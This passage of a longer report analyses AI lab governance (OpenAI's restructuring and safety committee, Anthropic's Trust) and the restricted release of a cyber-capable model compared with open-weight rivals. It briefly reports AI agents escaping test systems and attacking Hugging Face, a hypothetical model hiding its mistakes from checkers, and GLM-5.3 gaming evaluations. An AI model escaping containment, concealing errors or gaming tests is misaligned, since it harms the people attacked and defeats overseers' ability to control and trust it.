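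Small differences in letter grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The lowest grades also partly reflect which companies cooperated. The four lowest scorers were the only companies that did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, or graders may have less to give credit for when a company does not answer.

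Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit developers of open models. Mistral is right that a company can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers, though some would say the grade should reflect that risk. The larger limitation is that the experts can grade a company's policies, tests and disclosures but can't measure how likely it is to cause a disaster. A company could also earn good marks for a policy that it abandons when a rival catches up.

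### No charity to compare them with

Researchers can't find out how commercial ownership affects safety by comparing frontier labs with and without commercial owners, because every frontier lab has them. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, trains and publishes its own models, but they are well behind the frontier, so it doesn't have to decide whether to delay a dangerous model that would earn billions. No government runs a frontier lab either. Musk testified in 2026 that for-profit ownership creates "some safety risk", and agreed that this also applied to xAI (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). He didn't say how large the risk was, and nobody else has measured it.

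Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self doesn't show whether commercial ownership undermined safety. The nonprofit had legal control both when OpenAI created the Superalignment team and when it disbanded the team ten months later, and Microsoft had made most of its investment before the team was created. During those ten months, Altman defeated the board, two directors who had worried about oversight left, and Google and Anthropic caught up with GPT-4. Any of these changes could have led to the team losing its processors.

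Leike's move to Anthropic also counts against blaming ownership alone. He joined less than two weeks after resigning from OpenAI, to do much the same research. Anthropic had investors and sold products too, so he evidently thought a company's leaders could make a difference despite commercial pressure.

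## 2025 and 2026: the legal structures meant to keep profit from deciding

Every frontier lab has commercial owners. To prevent release decisions from being made for profit, a lab has to give someone with no financial stake the power to stop a release, and make that person hard to dismiss. OpenAI tried to do this with its nonprofit board, but in December 2024 it proposed ending that arrangement.

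### OpenAI's restructuring

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its for-profit arm to become a public benefit corporation and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have become a separate charity supporting work in health care, education and science. It would have held company shares reportedly worth about $30 billion, but had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

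OpenAI couldn't easily do this without the consent of two state governments. It was a Delaware nonprofit based in California, and the attorneys general of those states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to help, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, began a review in October 2024. After pressure from her and her Californian colleague Rob Bonta, OpenAI said on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It also said it would remove the caps on investors' returns. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, after both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments.

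A group of lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the original plan, one of them a former OpenAI employee, compared the old structure, the plan and the outcome in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025):

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes | No | On safety and security, and through its choice of directors |
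| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Perhaps 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to everything above the caps. In return it got shares worth about $130 billion and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the caps it abolished, so outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation got a fair price. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which shows about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and $167 billion in assets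 at the end.

The exchange also changed what the Foundation stands to gain. Under the caps, most of its possible income depended on OpenAI becoming one of the most profitable companies in history. Now it gains from every rise in the share price, as any investor does. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presented this as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that the more OpenAI succeeded, the more the Foundation would have to spend on philanthropy. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would make the Foundation favour speed when the public needed caution. The warrant's target, a tenfold rise in 15 years, requires growth of about 17 per cent a year. If the price had risen ninefold with a year to go, the Foundation would be in much the same position as the airlines Madsen studied, which had more accidents when they were close to a profit target.

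### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Investors would find it hard to vote out a cautious board. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but while the Foundation holds 26 per cent of the votes, its opponents would need about 90 per cent of the rest (66.7 out of 74). Even then, shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

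On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On everything else, including lobbying, they only have to balance the mission against profit.

This rule is much stricter than the one a public benefit corporation normally has, but the mission is so broad that directors still have a lot of discretion. A director who believes that a new model will speed up cancer research can vote to release it early and truthfully say that she considered only humanity's interests. She might even count the medical research that the Foundation could fund if its shares rose in value. The rule stops directors from openly trading safety against profit, but it can't stop them from sincerely believing that OpenAI's success is good for everyone.

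The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has a more definite power. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring. OpenAI has not published the 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so the committee may have less authority than it seems to.

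The Foundation also lost a limit on Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI. The company had to adopt the 2018 Charter as its guiding principles, including the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. But that promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

### The committee's first year

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had also caused delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, describes this as encouraging.

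Kolter's statement is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's nonprofit directors can hold back a model without provoking a revolt like the one in November 2023. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were delayed, for how long or what the delays cost. He could have been describing a two-day delay to a minor product or a two-month delay to a flagship. The lack of resistance might mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't asked for much.

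The committee also depends on the company for information. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it had told the committee about earlier escapes from its test systems before its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents were running in training and tests, so a power to halt releases would have done little to stop them. The committee oversees model development as well as releases, but it has to know about a test to object to it.

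Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to appoint at least one director besides Kolter who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this a last-minute appointment, although it came about six weeks before the deadline. Its stronger complaint is that nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

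Those nine owe one duty to the Foundation's charitable purpose and another to the company, whose investors they must consider on most questions. Some also have outside business interests. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website. Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Directors whose firms are waiting for a model, or sell power or chips to the lab that makes it, have a reason to want it on time even if they own no OpenAI shares. These interests don't show that anyone has voted badly.

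It is also unclear who does the committee's work. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. OpenAI must give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs at no charge. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone was overseeing the company full time, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Such staff could exist without a public announcement, but Taylor's evidence at the trial makes that less likely. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

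OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had not done so by early September 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. OpenAI may plan to publish later, perhaps so that the report covers a full year. Until then, the public has to rely mainly on a few answers Kolter gave in a lawsuit about something else.

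The attorneys general have better access. OpenAI's senior executives must meet the attorneys general's staff at least quarterly, and the company must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to reduce the Foundation's rights. The attorneys general can also sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission, and California's has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. These powers could soon matter more, because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation and the committee will keep their powers after the sale.

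### What a public benefit corporation owes

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance several interests but doesn't say how much weight to give each. A court will accept the directors' decision if they informed themselves and had no personal interest in the outcome, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

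Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they normally need at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2 per cent. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 per cent would be $30 billion, so listing the shares makes it much easier to find someone who can sue. But people who buy $2 million worth of shares usually want to make money, so they are at least as likely to complain that the directors thought too much about humanity as that they thought too little.

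At OpenAI, the attorneys general added the rule about considering only the mission, and they can enforce the duties of the Foundation's directors. Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has no comparable supervisor and relies instead on controlling who becomes a director.

### Anthropic's Trust and founders

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public, and the shares have since begun trading. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

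| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
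| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have a reason to weigh the public's interests properly when a decision could have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". The trustees choose their own successors, so neither investors nor managers can easily replace them with more compliant people.

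The founders control most of the decisions that the Trust doesn't. Their single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide. Their share of the equity is much smaller. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, a portion that KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. Their whole stake is therefore worth about $140 billion, or a little over 9 per cent of the company.

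Public investors can't elect any director if the founders and the Trust disagree with them. They are buying a claim on profits with hardly any control rights. This only partly answers Roose, because only the Trust separates control from a personal financial interest. The founders are commercial owners too, even if they give most of the money away. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are Anthropic's chief executive and president, and Daniela also chairs the board.

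The Trust can lose its powers if the arrangement is changed, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) set out three ways to change it. The trustees could agree to a change with the shareholders. They could also agree to one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Or a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent. This third route was a "failsafe" for investors, and the majority it required would grow over time. Anthropic called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment" and evidently wanted a way to end it.

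If the 2026 charter keeps that third route and counts the founders' special share, no majority could remove the Trust's powers without the founders. If the rule required 75 per cent, the founders would need another 24.9 per cent on top of their 50.1, or about half of the votes that public investors hold. The trustees' independence from the founders would then depend on about half of the other voters refusing to join the founders against the trustees.

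Anthropic has also planned for the special shares changing hands or ending. If someone not committed to its mission acquires the Trust's share, the directors will still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Once most of the founders have left and their share has ended, the board will split into three groups elected in different years. If the Trust were also gone, a buyer would need to win two annual elections to replace most of the directors. This would slow a hostile takeover, but it would also slow shareholders who thought the company had become careless.

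### A two-month delay

Suppose each lab has a model ready to sell. The safety team has found that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking it, and wants two months to find out why. A rival is about to release something similar, so waiting will cost a lot of revenue. The chief executive at any lab can agree to wait. The legal structure matters if he refuses, or if he agrees and the investors object.

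If Altman refuses, the Safety and Security Committee can halt the release. It doesn't have to dismiss him or persuade the company's board, and the company's directors can't lawfully object on the grounds of what waiting would likely cost. But the committee depends on somebody telling it about the problem. It also belongs to a board on which nine of eleven members also serve the company, and a board can normally change who sits on its committees. If those directors replaced Kolter for being too strict, the attorneys general would probably have to go to court to protect the committee's independence, and by then the model might be on sale.

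If Amodei refuses, Anthropic's board can overrule him, but the Trust can't. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust acts by choosing directors, and its disclosed powers don't let it dismiss the chief executive. If most of the directors supported him, the trustees would have to learn of the dispute, agree that it was serious and replace some directors, and then the new directors would have to act. The company could release the model before this process finished. The Trust is therefore better suited to correcting a company that has been careless for a year than to stopping one release.

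Anthropic's structure protects a cautious chief executive much better than OpenAI's does. If Amodei wants to wait and investors are furious, the founders and the Trust can keep every director who supports him. OpenAI's investors would also struggle to remove its directors, but they have an easier way to pressure the company because it still has to raise money privately. According to Mint, it has raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally sought in its latest round.

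Alphabet and Meta have no body like the committee or the Trust. The directors of an ordinary company may delay a product if they think the delay is good for the company's long-term value, and courts seldom second-guess them, but they have no special duty to protect the public. Alphabet's founders held a majority of the votes at the end of 2023, so they could support or replace a board that ordered a delay. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, so investors can't stop him from delaying a product, and nobody can remove him without his consent if he chooses not to.

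Meta's case also shows that less shareholder power doesn't necessarily mean more safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* recalls that Meta resisted for years when activist shareholders tried to raise child safety as an issue at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Some of Meta's owners had asked for more care, and the founder's control helped the company ignore them. Anthropic's founders may be more careful than Zuckerberg, but the 50.1 per cent would protect them from shareholder pressure just as well if they weren't.

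None of these structures covers the money lost to the delay. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $3.7 billion a month, and made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. If waiting cost it a fifth of its monthly revenue for two months, it would lose about $1.5 billion, more than its operating loss for all nine months. The OpenAI Foundation would also lose money. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a delay that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost it about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it had planned to spend on charitable work in the next year. The best reason for giving Kolter and the Anthropic trustees the decision is that they would lose nothing personally.

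### Do they all yield to the market?

Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law and AI at Queen's University in Canada, thinks all these structures fail under financial pressure. On 19 November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, published *Public Good or Private Gain?*, her comparison of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. She writes that they all "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest.

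She compares the conduct of companies with different legal forms. Google belongs to an ordinary corporation, OpenAI has gone from charity to capped-profit company to public benefit corporation, and Anthropic has its Trust. If they behave much the same despite these differences, legal form probably doesn't drive their conduct. This fits with the safety grades, which put Google DeepMind just behind OpenAI, and with how hastily both companies released models in 2025.

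But three companies are a small sample, and they all compete in the same market. The comparison can show that no legal form has freed a company from competition, but not how Anthropic would have behaved without a Trust, or OpenAI without its committee. Rushed releases are also more likely than delays to become public. Everybody can see a new model, and staff may complain to reporters if it was rushed. Customers don't know when a committee has quietly delayed one, and Kolter's two delays became public only because Musk sued.

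In Lévesque's account, financial pressure comes from the cost of training and running AI, which forces companies to keep raising money. By her figures, OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, or $1.34 for every dollar it earned, while Anthropic's operating loss in 2026 was less than 4 cents per dollar. Needing less from investors may have given Anthropic more freedom to be careful in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2024, but investors are not the only source of pressure. Anthropic has also made large commitments to its suppliers, and NDTV Profit puts its cloud liabilities at $750 billion. A company with bills of that size needs its revenue to keep growing even if its shareholders can't vote anybody out.

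Lévesque (2026) made a more modest claim in *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report two weeks earlier, writing that corporate structure alone doesn't force AI companies to live up to their missions. That claim is very well supported. A structure allows somebody to put safety first, but that person still has to know about the danger, want to act and find a way to pay for it. The stronger claim, that companies resolve every tension in favour of money, is probably false if either of the delays Kolter described cost OpenAI anything.

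Taylor described OpenAI's arrangement as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, and said that its mission and commercial success would advance together. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plans, but it warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Companies fill prospectuses with warnings about things that may never happen, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. But shareholders who lost money when Anthropic held back a model would find it hard to claim that they had not been warned.

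OpenAI's most direct answer to Lévesque is that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". It says this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which it did not write as a reply to Lévesque. It also complains that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs are following comparable standards, and it calls for shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. If competition puts careful companies at such a disadvantage, Lévesque is right that a company's own legal structure is not enough.

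## 2026: a withheld model and how soon others matched it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The case is a good test of containment because Anthropic kept the weights private and chose who could use the model, while government institutes and security companies measured how soon other developers' models could do similar work.

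### Why Anthropic restricted the model

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, read private data or take control of the machine. Many go unnoticed for years because few people have the skill to find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the thousands of flaws without human guidance.

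Anyone with that model could have used it to break into hospitals or banks. But the companies and volunteers who maintain the software could also use it to find the same flaws first, so Anthropic gave it to them and not to the public, to give them a head start. It never claimed it could keep the capability to itself for good, and wrote that, given the rate of progress, "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

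Project Glasswing is the scheme for using that time. Its eleven outside partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs, and attack their own systems to find weak points before anyone else did. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, since much of the world's software depends on maintainers with little money.

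Most of the world's hospitals, schools and small companies were not on the list. They could benefit only when a supplier repaired a flaw and they installed the update.

### A rival within the month

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

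Before the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the network, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On AISI's hardest single-skill tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73 per cent on expert tasks, so the three-point gap between the models means little.

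In May AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April. By then Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version was better than GPT-5.5. If two equally good models succeed nine times in twenty attempts between them, chance will produce a split at least as uneven as six to three more than a third of the time. The better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead is that its newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

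These tests are easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI counted both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. That is a poor reason to think Mythos Preview was harmless, because two companies can reach a dangerous level in the same month.

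Anthropic controlled the capability alone for only a few weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it. But OpenAI also kept its model's weights private, so anyone who wanted the capability had to go through one of two companies, either of which could refuse them.

### GLM-5.3

An open-weight model would remove that control. In June the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had closed the gap. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned the same week that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

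Uren was too early. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones for 11 steps and then stalled, well short of the 22 that Mythos Preview had averaged. The next strong candidate was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested together in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

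Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, gave selected security partners access first, and released the weights about two weeks later. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie said the gains came from further training of the same base model, which has 743 billion weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. If these accounts are right, Z.ai didn't need to train a larger model from scratch for these gains, and limits on its chip supply would have slowed it less than they slow a full training run.

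Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, and Kumari (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran its own evaluation. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes that evaluation, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds Irregular's figures for closed models.

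| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack on the part of Chrome that runs web code (ExploitBench) | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program | Anthropic | 4 of 100 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| Attacks with several dependent stages | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests |
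| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: lower |

The two models scored about the same on ExploitBench, at 12 and 14 per cent, and chance could easily account for a gap of six successes in 410 attempts. But in Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed fewer than a quarter of the scenarios, while the leading closed models completed nearly all of theirs. GLM-5.3 still did better than any open model Irregular had tested before. The closed models' scenarios came from separate tests and may not have been equally hard, though that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

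Both results could be right, because the tests measure different skills. In ExploitBench, a model has to attack one program, whereas in Irregular's scenarios it has to plan a long operation, move between machines and recover from its mistakes. GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up on the first skill well before the second. Z.ai's own scores follow a similar pattern, with GLM-5.3 about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, at finding flaws but behind it at exploiting them.

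Memory may also have inflated some of the scores. In another of Irregular's tests, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so memory doesn't necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage over them. But it makes any model's high scores on old, well-known flaws less convincing.

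The strongest evidence that GLM-5.3 can do more than pass tests is a session in which Anthropic's researchers used it to look for flaws nobody had found, which it couldn't have remembered. It found several in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. But skilled researchers were working with it, and one successful session isn't enough to tell how often it would fail.

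Anthropic competes with open models, so it gains if governments become more suspicious of them. But it also told its own customers that a free model had nearly equalled one it considered too dangerous to sell, which is poor advertising. Z.ai had a reason to want high scores too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says such results directly affect Chinese labs' share prices and help them raise capital, and that many labs buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. Both companies therefore benefited from GLM-5.3 looking powerful, so Irregular's less flattering figures deserve at least as much weight as theirs.

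### How long the lag was

Before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, AISI published its first estimate of open-weight models' lag on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

NIST (2026), the American standards institute that includes CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 had cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. That again means a lag of about four months.

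| Open model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
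| GLM-5.3, weights in August 2026 | ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Between 4 and 5 months |

The two institutes' agreement on four months makes the figure more credible, though they also test models together and may share some blind spots. AISI's single-skill figure comes from 70 tasks, only eight of them at expert level, with five attempts at each. AISI considers its simulated networks weaker evidence because it has so few of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them.

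AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. GLM-5.3's results partly answer that question. On ExploitBench, this open model caught up with Mythos Preview about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced it, close to the general lag for open models in 2026. The lag is a little longer if counted from first use, because some partners had Mythos Preview several weeks before the announcement. On Irregular's scenarios, the lag could be much longer. Irregular compared GLM-5.3's progress to a pattern it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months earlier, in December 2025.

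It is hard to tell how much of this lag Anthropic caused. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which made it much harder for rivals to distil the model. But Z.ai could have learned from other models, and Anthropic's announcement gave it a reason to train for the same skills. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, GLM-5.3 might have arrived a few weeks earlier, or no earlier. The restriction's more important effect was to keep attackers from using Mythos Preview itself during those 20 weeks. But GPT-5.5 could do similar work from April, so that protection depended partly on how well OpenAI policed its customers.

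### Open weights as a defence

Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that the model's cyber skills developed faster than the company had expected. In a Reuters report, Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that Z.ai was, as far as he knew, the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

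Users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, so these measures protect Z.ai's own service much better than they protect the public from the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Two weeks gives selected partners enough time to test a model, but hardly enough to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

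Z.ai responds that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. A hospital that wants to check its software for flaws may not be allowed to send the code, or patient records stored with it, to an American company. It can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Axios reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 for its own defence. Open models also help the many organisations that Anthropic didn't invite into Glasswing.

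They are also cheaper, so a small charity could afford to use one to check its website. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro shared with Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost 28 cents and Claude cost $12.50.

Attackers get the same discount, and they need to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. But the defender can search its own code before publishing it and has permission to change it. An open model therefore greatly helps careful defenders, but puts those who never run it or never install updates in more danger. This is the best argument for a period of restricted access before an equivalent open model arrives. The makers of widely used software can use that period to protect customers who won't protect themselves.

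### What the months bought

The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 critical flaws, according to Cyber Security News's account of the project's initial report. That figure doesn't show how many were repaired. When Anthropic announced the project in April, it could confirm repairs for the three examples it described in detail, including the one in OpenBSD.

Repair is slower than discovery because a person usually has to confirm the flaw, change the code without breaking anything else, and publish an update. Suppose the partners had found 10,000 flaws by the first day and the maintainers could repair 200 a week. They would have repaired 4,000 by the time the weights of GLM-5.3 came out 20 weeks later, and each extra week of delay would have allowed 200 more repairs. Not all of the remaining 6,000 would be an immediate danger, because a weaker model might never find the hardest ones. Hiring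 enough people to double the weekly repairs would have fixed 8,000 flaws in the same 20 weeks, as many as doubling the delay would have.

Publishing an update leaves users exposed until they install it, and attackers can learn from the update where the flaw was. Anthropic gave the smaller model GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and it cost $20.40. A company that takes a month to install updates may be in more danger after an update is published than before.

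Defenders kept one advantage after August, because they could move to newer models. On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to more security professionals through three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. An attacker using GLM-5.3 may therefore face defenders with a better model. This helps a software company that keeps searching its code with the latest model, but it doesn't protect an old machine in a clinic that nobody has updated since spring.

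The wave of disclosures in October 2026 came a few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether such models had led to a surge in newly found flaws. Software makers normally disclose a flaw only once they have a repair, so a flaw disclosed in October might have been found by a Glasswing partner in May, by an outsider using GLM-5.3 in September, or by a person who used no AI at all. A public notice usually describes the flaw and may credit whoever reported it, but it needn't name the tool they used.

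Some of the disclosures could eventually be traced to Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and finding a different text with the same code is practically impossible. When Anthropic later publishes a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had that description in April. This works only for flaws whose hashes Anthropic published. People who search for flaws with GLM-5.3 on their own computers leave no such record, and those who plan to exploit what they find have a strong reason not to disclose it.

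## 2026: whether the companies slowed down when it cost them

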